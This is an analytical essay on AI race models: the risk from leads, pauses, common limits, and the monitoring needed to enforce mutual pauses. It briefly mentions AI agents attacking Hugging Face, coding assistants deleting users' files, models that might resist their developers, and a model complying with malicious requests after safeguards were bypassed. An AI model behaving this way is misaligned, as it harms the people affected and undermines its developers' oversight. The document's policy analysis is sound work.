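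Winning is worth 0, a disaster is worth −1 to both states, and losing is worth −e, where e is again enmity. Suppose the leader is at the second level, the follower is at the first, and both learn slowly. Each attempt with the weaker version has a 30 percent chance of settling the race. Because this is the most advanced version the follower can build, that 30 percent includes a 10 percent chance of disaster for the follower, compared with only 1 percent for the leader.

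If the follower keeps trying until something happens, it causes a disaster a third of the time and wins the rest of the time, so its expected payoff is −0.33. A follower that otherwise expects to lose will take this gamble if its enmity is 0.5, because −0.33 is better than −0.5, but not if its enmity is 0.2.

In the high-enmity case, the leader also makes attempts, and the two states are equally likely to settle the race. The risk of disaster is then about 18 percent. If the follower catches up before the race is settled, the risk drops to about 3 percent, because the follower can use the same version as safely as the leader does. In the low-enmity case, the follower waits while it is behind, and the risk never rises above about 3 percent.

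Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern more generally. A race with a clear leader is more dangerous than an even one if enmity is high and the follower's technology is good enough to give it a real chance of winning. The leader may then take more risk too, to finish before the follower causes a disaster. If the follower's technology rarely works, or the follower does not much mind losing, the follower waits, and the race becomes more dangerous as the follower catches up. Higher enmity never makes the race safer.

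In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, a large gap removes the danger. The follower is still the less careful side in both models. Emery and colleagues show that the follower in the Armstrong model chooses a caution of (1 − e)Δ/e, where Δ is the gap and e is the enmity. With a gap of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's caution is 0.5 and the follower's is 0.25. The follower's carelessness does no harm in that model because the follower never wins and only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. All the danger comes from the leader cutting corners to stay in front, which it does most when its rival is close. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state can use its technology while it is still behind, so a desperate follower can cause a disaster by itself.

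For AI, the effect of a lead on risk depends on whether the first project to succeed could prevent all others from finishing. If it could, only its own caution would matter, and a close race would be the main worry. If AI becomes dangerous at some fixed level of capability and nobody stops the follower from getting there, a follower six months behind will have a dangerous system six months after the leader, so the follower's caution matters too. The frequent changes of leader among American developers so far look more like the second case.

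### A laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race by pairing participants recruited online and asking each to play a company developing a technology. Their analysis covers 338 people. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also brought a higher immediate payoff of 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for choosing Safe.

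The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

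Even at the highest maximum, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 each. A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who always chooses Safe wins the whole prize and expects about 99, allowing for a 10 percent chance of a setback. If both always choose Unsafe, each expects only about 7.

The results supported neither of the two predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent, and their general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. Instead, they responded to their rivals' choices. When a player was level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 80 percent higher if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

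The evidence for the effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step it was behind, enough to turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect is slightly reversed, with those ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that the patterns may not be causal.

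The rules also gave a losing player little reason to be careful. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone far behind could choose Unsafe, collect the higher payment and risk nothing unless they caught up. A company that trails in AI, however, could be sued or shut down after an accident, and a catastrophe could harm it whether it won or lost. Companies and governments also decide in groups, over years, with far more at stake. The experiment supports the idea that people respond to one risk by taking another, but it is weak evidence of how far a real developer would go after falling behind.

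### More companies and a shared danger

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it arrives. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they would all expect to be better off if nobody built AGI.

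This can be rational because a firm that stays out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, as Dziuda explains in a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (UChicago Harris, 2026). Suppose the winner gets 10 and the losers get 0 if all goes well, everyone gets −20 if there is a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 60 percent no matter who wins. Winning is then worth −8 on average and losing is worth −12, so every firm would rather win.

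The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice in this example. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this is generally true of the race to AGI, and that rivals will deploy their systems as if the risk did not exist. But this only follows if a firm's haste hardly changes the risk. If a firm could win only by raising the chance of catastrophe from 60 to 80 percent, winning would be worth −14, and the firm would do better to let its rival win.

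In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because firms that expect to gain from it also spend more on safety, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. Limiting everyone's computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a market with only two or three developers.

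Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies a similar race. Each laboratory chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable, while 5 percent always goes to safety research. The race covers the takeoff period, from AI that automates AI engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them have at stake, and surviving laboratories compete for a commercial prize.

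| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, if speed does not affect who gets the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, under the common limit that is best for them jointly | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

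Delay makes AI safer in this model because safety research continues in the meantime. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers the industry's cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over time) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of getting the prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. For three laboratories this comes to 8.3 percent. Under a common limit, a reduction of 0.25 percent is enough, because slowing everyone down equally does not change who gets the prize and the laboratories count the whole danger instead of a third of it each.

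Both the prize and the shared danger are needed to explain the speed of the race. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent if speed did not affect who got the prize, and to 33 percent if speed still mattered but each laboratory took into account all the danger from its own research.

These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The row for three laboratories is an assumption, because Gan chose κ so that three racing laboratories would spend half of their computing power on capability. The model also leaves out the benefits of AI to customers while the laboratories wait, which partly explains why the best common limit almost stops research for years.

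In this model, a laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. If every laboratory published its capability research at once, none could get ahead, and Gan finds that they would slow down to the pace of the common limit. Bostrom feared the opposite, that openness would leave rivals too close together to take any precautions. Closeness is dangerous when a little extra speed can put one rival ahead, as it can for the level teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model. With complete and immediate publication, extra speed would gain a laboratory nothing. Real companies publish late and keep some of their research private, so some of the incentive to race would remain.

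### Does safety really cost speed?

All of these models assume that a more careful project is slower or less likely to win. Rendall and colleagues likewise assume that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. They worry that a race would leave less time for safety research and divert money from it.

But some safety work makes a product better. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The training made the model more truthful and better at following instructions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that safety investments are hard to separate from quality improvements, and predicts that fierce competition will encourage precautions against many kinds of accident. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on LessWrong, a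 reader made a similar point about Armstrong and colleagues' model, suggesting that teams may need some safety for their AI to work at all.

Suppose that in their model the first 40 percent of caution does not slow a team down. A follower then gains nothing by dropping its caution below 0.4. With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a caution of 0.5 instead of 0.1, because the follower could not overtake it even by cutting its own caution to 0.4. The risk falls from 90 to 50 percent. If no amount of caution slowed a team down, both teams would choose complete safety and the size of the gap would not matter.

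This only helps if the precautions that customers pay for also prevent disasters. Customers soon notice when a coding assistant deletes their files, but they can't easily tell whether a model would resist its developers in some rare situation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that AI companies neglect research on such unlikely catastrophes, and cites a growing number of reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. The assumption that safety work slows developers down is more plausible for these risks.

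Making a technology safer can also lead rivals to use it sooner. Stafford and colleagues give an example with an enmity of 0.3, in which a leader and a follower decide whether to use the most powerful version they can build. If each use has more than a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, both wait, and they use only a weaker version even if the follower catches up. If the chance is between 17 and 20 percent, they use the most powerful version once the follower catches up. Below 17 percent, they use it at every stage. A research advance that lowered the chance of disaster per use from 21 to 19 percent, or from 18 to 16, would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Larger improvements reduce the risk, because an almost harmless technology does little damage however often states use it.

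The laboratories in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* react in the same way, but less strongly. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the laboratories kept to their old pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. Because they speed up in response, it falls only to 66 percent. Requiring each of them to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent lowers the chance only to 54 percent, because they put all the rest into capability research. Adding the best common limit on speed to that requirement would lower it to 4 percent. Gan therefore doubts that the accord six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 will slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but lets each company choose its own pace.

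## How far a leader can slow down on its own

A leader can spend its lead on safety by slowing down instead of stopping. The catch-up equation gives the speed below which the follower will eventually pass the leader.

### The overtaking threshold

Suppose the leader advances at a steady speed v. The follower advances at a + dG, where a is its own research speed, G is the gap, and d is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. The gap therefore changes at the rate

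v − a − dG

and stops changing when it reaches

(v − a)/d

If v is greater than a, the gap shrinks towards this size and never reaches zero. If v is less than a, the gap closes and the follower overtakes unless the leader finishes first. To keep some lead, the leader only has to match the speed of the follower's own research, which Gan calls the overtaking threshold. The follower also gains speed from copying, but that gain shrinks towards zero as the gap closes.

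In the earlier example the follower was 6 units behind a leader that moved 1 unit a month, with a = 0.203 and d = 0.133. If the leader slows down and keeps to its new speed, the long-run results are:

| Leader's speed (units a month) | Gap in the long run | Catch-up time in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 units | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 2.2 units | 6.8 months |
| 0.3 | 0.73 units | 2.9 months |
| 0.1 | Follower overtakes after 16 months | None |
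| 0 | Follower overtakes after 12 months | None |

A leader that slows to 0.3 units a month stays ahead for as long as the race lasts. But if it later had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in about 3 months instead of 12. Most of that reduction comes in the first year at the slower speed, after which the gap is 1.8 units and the catch-up time is just under 6 months.

A leader can therefore stay ahead while losing the time it would need to respond to a problem. Suppose it finds a fault in its newest model that would take six months to fix. At the start, it could halt, repair the model and still be ahead. After two years at 0.3 units a month, it would lose its lead during the repair, even though it had been ahead until then.

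### A pause and a slower pace

Gan's main model uses accelerating speeds instead of these steady ones. As in Gan's laboratory race, the leader would get through the takeoff period in 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of causing a catastrophe on the way. Each month of using a capable model adds danger, and so does each step to a stronger one. Three quarters of the danger comes in the upper half of the capability scale, which the leader covers in the last three months.

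Safety research reduces the danger at every later level. A year of research at the ordinary effort, which uses 5 percent of the leader's computing power, cuts later danger by 64 percent. Gan chose this figure so that a year's delay would lower the leader's risk to 40 percent, the AI Futures Project's guess at what good regulation could achieve. Because the figure was set to match a guess, the results below are illustrations rather than forecasts.

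| What the leader does while the follower races | Chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | Part of that chance due to the follower | Chance of catastrophe if the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| Pauses for 12 months and gives all its computing power to customers | 71% | 18 points | 96% |
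| Spends 5% on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| Spends 0.85% on capability research and 25% on safety throughout | 67% | 64 points | 67% |
| Keeps its monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| Uses only older models in its research | 87% | 36 points | 97% |

The pause can last at most 12 months, because the follower has caught up by then. The leader can accept restarting with no lead only because its research is so much faster than the follower's.

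A 12-month pause also delays the finish by only about five months. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so the leader restarts with four times as much as it had and covers the takeoff period in about 11 months instead of 18. Most of the benefit comes from what the leader learns during the pause, when it switches half of its computing power from capability research to safety. If it uses that half to serve customers instead, the chance of catastrophe is 71 percent rather than 29 percent.

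Spending 5 percent on capability research throughout delays the leader's arrival by about 15 months. The chance of catastrophe is higher than with the pause, but the leader always has at least 4.5 months of catch-up time in reserve.

In this model, the leader can cut capability research from 50 percent of its computing power to 0.86 percent, and the follower will still never overtake it. The threshold is so low because the follower's research is equivalent to only 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power, and 1.7 percent of 50 is about 0.86.

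The 1.7 percent figure is an inference from the AI Futures Project's two judgements about the American lead, and it may be much too low for China. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China. If a follower had a tenth of the leader's computing power and used it equally well, the threshold would be 5 percent. The policy in the fourth row of the table would then be exactly at that threshold, and the leader's reserve of time would shrink towards zero.

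### If the leader's arrival does not end the danger

The lower figures all depend on the assumption that the danger ends when the first project finishes, for example because the winner uses its AI to protect the world from everyone else's. Gan states this assumption but does not derive it.

If the follower instead carries on to the finish, the chance of catastrophe is 99 percent in a full-speed race and still 94 percent with the 12-month pause. The leader's extra safety research makes its own AI safer, but the follower later goes through the same dangerous levels, and in the model it learns about safety half as fast.

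The best policy also depends on whether the first arrival ends the danger. If it does, the short pause does best; otherwise the slowest policy in the table does, at 67 percent. A slow leader gives the follower less to copy, so the follower also takes longer and has more time to learn about safety. A government choosing between a short halt and a long slowdown would therefore need to judge whether the winner could, and would, stop everyone else.

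The leader can also try to make the follower safer. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full speed, the chance of catastrophe with the pause would fall from 94 percent to 62 percent. If the follower learned at its usual rate but adopted half of the leader's advances in safety, the chance would be 47 percent. A leader that pauses for safety research but keeps the results secret gives up much of the benefit.

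There is some evidence that real followers are less careful. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but CAISI is a government body. The two findings concern disclosure and misuse, which are only part of what Gan means by safety.

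### Why slowing down late can backfire

The last two rows of the table show rules that limit the leader's research. Under the first, the leader slows down just enough to keep its monthly risk below a fixed ceiling. Under the second, it may do research only with AI models that are some months old. Without a follower, the first rule would lower the leader's risk from 75 percent to 65 percent, and the second would lower it to 68 percent. With the follower racing, the first rule would raise the total risk from 80 percent to 97 percent, and the second would raise it to 87 percent.

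Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when its models are most capable. This gives the follower, which obeys no such rule, time to catch up. For months there are then two very capable projects instead of one, and the second has done less safety research. At full speed, the leader would have finished before the follower reached those capability levels. A limit on research spending that applies from the start puts more of the delay at lower capability levels, where a month of waiting is less dangerous.

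This is a problem for the AI Futures Project's August 2026 argument for slowing down most in the late stages. The group reasoned that haste is riskiest then, and that time is worth more because the AI is capable enough to help with safety research. That reasoning also holds in Gan's model for the leader's own project, but it leaves out the leader's exposure to a rival. The group did concede that spending the time at lower capability levels may be better if rivals can easily steal or distil the leader's models.

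Gan's result depends on the danger ending when the first project arrives. If the danger continues, the follower goes through the late stages whatever the leader does, and the total is 99 and 97 percent under the two rules, no higher than in a race.

### Spending the lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the leading developers to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to make AI follow human intentions. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. He was also worried by AI's growing role in building its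 successors and by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face.

In Gan's simulations, a leader acting alone could gain one extra year by cutting the share of its computing power spent on capability research to somewhat more than 5 percent. To gain two, it would have to cut that share to about 1.6 percent, which is not far above the threshold even with Gan's weak follower. Amodei does not want to go that far. According to The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake, and he wants it accompanied by chip restrictions and protection against theft and distillation.

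A single company is less able to slow down than a country. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety commitments, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The news site Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No model since GPT-4 has led Epoch AI's index for even four months. If leads are usually that short, the condition for pausing will rarely be met, and it is least likely to be met in a close race, when developers are least cautious in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

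The AI Futures Project proposes that all American developers slow down together, so that none loses ground to another. Their lead over China then becomes the one that matters. The group's simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A longer-lasting option requires them to use at least 70 percent of it for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. If Chinese dominance seemed imminent, the United States could speed up again.

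A foreign rival restricts how low a common limit on capability research can be set. A limit of 0.06 percent of computing power suited Gan's three laboratories best, but it would let the foreign rival overtake them after about 14 months. When the rival is taken into account and safety spending stays at 5 percent, the best common limit is 2.5 percent. The chance of catastrophe is then 57 percent if the first arrival ends the danger.

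### Widening it first

Anthropic's May paper put more weight on getting further ahead, and argued that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic expected that if Chinese laboratories were close behind, companies would rush to release models without proper precautions and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also feared that the Chinese government would use the best AI for repression and military advantage, and thought China would be more willing to negotiate about safety with a rival that was well ahead.

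IFP makes a similar case. It estimates the current lead at about eight months and thinks tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could add several more. It also cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation could add another seven. In the best case, the lead would exceed two years. Companies could then move computing power from automated AI research to safety and security with less fear of losing.

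In Gan's model a wider lead does make a pause more useful:

| Change to the follower | Longest pause | Chance of catastrophe with that pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Own research speed cut by a quarter | 13.5 months | 24% |
| Rate of copying halved | 15.2 months | 18% |

The last column assumes that the first arrival ends the danger and that the leader spends all of the longer pause on safety research.

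A longer lead does not always allow an equally longer pause. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6 to 7 months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. Ending all copying would then double the measured lead. But if the American laboratories halted, the Chinese ones would still need only 13 to 14 months to reach the same point by themselves, hardly longer than the year the AI Futures Project expects them to need now. On these figures, better security would lengthen the lead much more than the time a leader could pause before being caught. Reducing the follower's access to chips would lengthen both.

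A lead widened for the sake of safety may also be used for other purposes. In Anthropic's scenario of success, American models are far ahead and the lead is still growing. If the United States were using its lead to slow down, we would expect the lead to shrink.

### Not slowing down at all

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he argued that the United States must not lose its advantage over China, because "whoever wins AI wins". If that is true, second place is worth almost nothing, and a country should take large risks to avoid it, as in RAND's winner-take-all example.

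How much risk is worth taking also depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is. Someone who puts the danger of a full-speed takeoff at something like 75 percent should be willing to give up much of a lead to reduce it. Someone who puts it at 1 percent would gain little from the same sacrifice and would still lose the benefits of having AI sooner.

ChinaTalk disputes that slowing down would give China the lead. It compares the Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who rides in another's slipstream and so slows when the front rider does. It expects limits on American developers' computing power to shrink the lead but not eliminate it. If developers kept building at full speed but released each model six months later, Chinese laboratories would have six months' less progress to learn from, and the true gap might not shrink. The cyclist comparison matches the catch-up equation, in which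 halving the leader's speed eventually halves the follower's. By then, though, the follower is closer, and a larger share of its remaining speed comes from its own work.

China's public response was also hostile. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. The demand for chip restrictions makes that accusation easy to believe in Beijing, so measures that widen the lead may make it harder to persuade China to slow down too.

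### Is there enough time, and who would use it for safety?

A leader that plans a pause has to know how long its lead will last, but the estimates are rough. If the follower copies four fifths of the leader's progress, as in the example, a raw lead of four months gives a catch-up time of about 8 months, and a raw lead of eight months gives about 16. Both leads are within the AI Futures Project's range for the United States. A government that planned for 12 months could fall behind after 8, or sooner if copying did not fade as the gap narrowed.

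Being able to speed up again helps only if the leader notices the danger in time. A leader that has coasted at 0.3 units a month for a few years has 3 months to learn that the follower is close, decide what to do and get its research back to full speed.

A slowdown in one activity does not necessarily slow the whole project. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much better model to improve its successors. Anthropic said it would try a 14-day wait itself, and it also delayed the main training run of a new model by six weeks.

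In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that the proposed law would postpone AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait would postpone such AI by about 4 weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the takeoff period. The six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, because research continues in the meantime. These figures come from the group's own forecasting model, and Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 or 3 days is a little too low. The 14-day wait is the same kind of rule as the use of older models in Gan's simulations, so it could have the same drawback if China kept racing.

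Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei believes developers can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If China refused and was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research and proceed as slowly as it could without losing.

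## How long rivals have to answer a secret advance

A leader that wants more time than its lead allows has to get its rival to stop as well. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* begins with this exchange. Two rivals may both want to stop and still carry on, because each needs to know that the other has stopped and to discover any cheating while it can still respond.

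### When each side sees the other stop

In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a firm earns less when its rival advances, and the danger lasts until both firms have stopped permanently. The level of danger depends on the more advanced of the two technologies.

Suppose another month of work would permanently raise a firm's profits by 3 percent if its rival had stopped. The firm should carry on if that month also brings a 2 percent chance of a disaster that ends all profits, but stop if the chance is 4 percent. As the technology becomes more dangerous, the firms reach a point where stopping is best even for a firm whose rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past this point.

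To see why, suppose both firms have reached the limit and firm A stops. Firm B sees that its rival is now standing still, so its best choice is to stop too. Firm A can therefore end the danger at once by stopping. If it carried on, it could do no better than a firm whose rival stood still, and such a firm would rather stop.

The limit can still be high enough to make disaster likely. With the values from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm whose rival had made no progress would stop after 1.9 units of progress, with a 44 percent chance of disaster by that point. Two active rivals stop between 1.9 units and the limit of 3.5 units, where the chance is 78 percent. They go further because progress also wins customers from the other firm.

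### When the news arrives late

Now suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. Let each firm currently earn 1 a year and discount the future by 10 percent a year. While a firm races, its own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 percent a year, and a racing rival lowers them at a rate of 25 percent. Disasters arrive at a rate of one a year as long as any firm is racing.

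If both firms stop now, each gets 10. If both race until a disaster, each expects 1.18. A firm that stops alone expects 4.68 if its rival takes a year on average to notice and then stops too, but only 0.74 if the rival never notices. Stopping first is better than racing forever if the average delay is shorter than

(λ − α + β)/(rα)

where λ is the hazard rate, α and β are the rates at which a firm's own progress and its rival's change its profits, and r is the discount rate. Here the threshold is 15 years, which is so long because racing is so deadly in this example. With a longer delay, racing until disaster strikes is an equilibrium.

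With a shorter delay, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather the other stopped first. If the delay averages a year, a firm that keeps racing until it learns that its rival has stopped expects a payoff of 6.88, while the rival expects 4.68. If the delay averages a month, the payoffs are 9.6 and 9.1, so a firm gains much less by holding out. Fudenberg and Koh show that once detection is fast enough, the firms overshoot the limit on average by at most an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

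### When the rival might never stop

Faster detection can do harm if a firm fears that its rival will never stop. Suppose two firms agree to stop on the same day. Each can keep to the agreement or race on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. Waiting for confirmation protects a firm against a rival that never stops, but it prolongs the danger if the rival has in fact stopped. Faster detection shortens this extra period of danger, which makes waiting more tempting. But if both firms wait, both keep racing because neither sees the other stop.

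Faster detection has the opposite effect on a firm that is thinking of stopping first, because a willing rival would follow sooner. In the example above, a firm must put at least these probabilities on its rival being willing to stop:

| Average time to notice a stop | To stop together on an agreed date | To stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 9% | 17% |
| 1 year | 12% | 11% |
| 3 months | 29% | 6% |

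Suppose each firm thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the other is willing to stop. If detection takes two years on average, both can keep to an agreed date for stopping. If it takes one year, neither way of stopping works and they race until disaster strikes. If it takes three months, a firm does better by stopping first. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore break an understanding that worse monitoring had allowed, while a large improvement would help.

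### Progress that stays inside the laboratory

A firm in that game cannot restart, so it has no way to punish a rival that carries on. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down and speed up whenever they like. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the top speed for capabilities, and the danger begins when either firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. The firms can *pace*, advancing capabilities only as fast as safety, or race at top speed.

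If the hazard beyond the safe level is constant, two level firms prefer pacing to racing when it is at least

(1 − g)(α − β)

where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed. Suppose g is one half, α is 1 a year and β is 0.5. The threshold is then 25 percent a year. If the hazard is lower than that, permanent pacing is not an equilibrium, since either firm would do better by racing whatever its rival did.

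AI developers often use a model internally before they release it. If rivals see only released models, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before they react. With a six-month delay and g of one half, the firm gets ahead by three months' worth of progress at top speed. Its rival can then speed up too, but only to the same top speed, so it never closes the gap.

With a discount rate of 60 percent a year and a hazard of 30 percent a year, the firms in this example can sustain pacing only if the delay is at most about 7 months. At a hazard of 40 percent, the limit rises to 27 months. At 50 percent or more, they can sustain pacing at any delay, because racing is too dangerous to be worth the lead. Racing also remains an equilibrium at any delay.

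Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress before release, for instance to METR evaluators working inside the company. In this model, detecting a secret advance sooner makes pacing easier to sustain, because the other firm can respond by speeding up.

### The response window

The same threat supports the agreement in Gan's paper, in which a leading country and a follower both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If one side secretly restarts, the other can restart too, but it has to detect the advance within the time available to respond, which Gan calls the *response window*. When the follower advances secretly, this window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to get its research going again.

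The longer a pause lasts, the less time rivals have to answer a secret advance, even if both sides have kept the agreement until then. In Gan's model, the gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but computing power keeps doubling every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. A secret project that starts later therefore covers the same gap faster. With Gan's calibration, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it starts at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. Inspections that take ten months to uncover cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

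To find out how much monitoring the two sides need, Gan gives each outcome a value:

| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 |
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 20% | 3.2 |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

Gan chose these payoffs rather than estimating them. Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country, strategic control is worth another 4, and the countries expect to split that control equally unless one gets away with cheating. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5.

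### How much monitoring is enough, and how much is too much

Suppose inspectors would uncover a secret project at a rate of m per month, and the response window is w months. The project escapes detection for the whole window with probability e^(−mw). If inspectors find it in time, the other side restarts and both countries race. A country therefore has no reason to cheat if

2.5 ≥ 3.2e^(−mw) + 1.0(1 − e^(−mw))

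This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or

m ≥ 0.383/w

With a window of 12 months, m must be at least 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret project.

There is also a maximum for m. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to it than racing (2.5 instead of 1.0), so it will refuse any agreement in which m is more than 1.5/27, or 0.056. For both conditions to hold, the window must be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.9 months.

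| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to prevent cheating would leave each country with less than the 1.0 it expects from racing, so neither would agree to it. Even before then, cooperation is not guaranteed in the model, because racing is always an equilibrium.

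The minimum amount of monitoring makes cheating unprofitable on average, but it gives inspectors only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing its chance of success to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring. Each country would have to pay 5.2 for it, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating.

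### Is being overtaken a defeat?

In the model, the follower gets the full payoff of 3.2 if it passes the halted leader before the leader responds. But in Gan's own simulation of the race, the leader can be overtaken and still finish the takeoff period first. This happens when the follower secretly restarts on the first day and the leader waits out a planned three-year pause. The leader's research is so much faster that it still finishes first, in month 39.6. The payoffs therefore make more sense if even a temporary lead is valuable, for instance because a country can use it for military or political advantage before either side finishes, than if the countries care about who finishes first.

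The leader's threat to restart must also be believable. It is believable under the chosen payoffs, which give the leader 1.0 for racing and only 0.6 for waiting, but these assume that a race has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. In Gan's simulation, a race from the start has an 80 percent chance. At that risk the leader would rather let the follower win than race it, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk, and the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months. The agreement therefore works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

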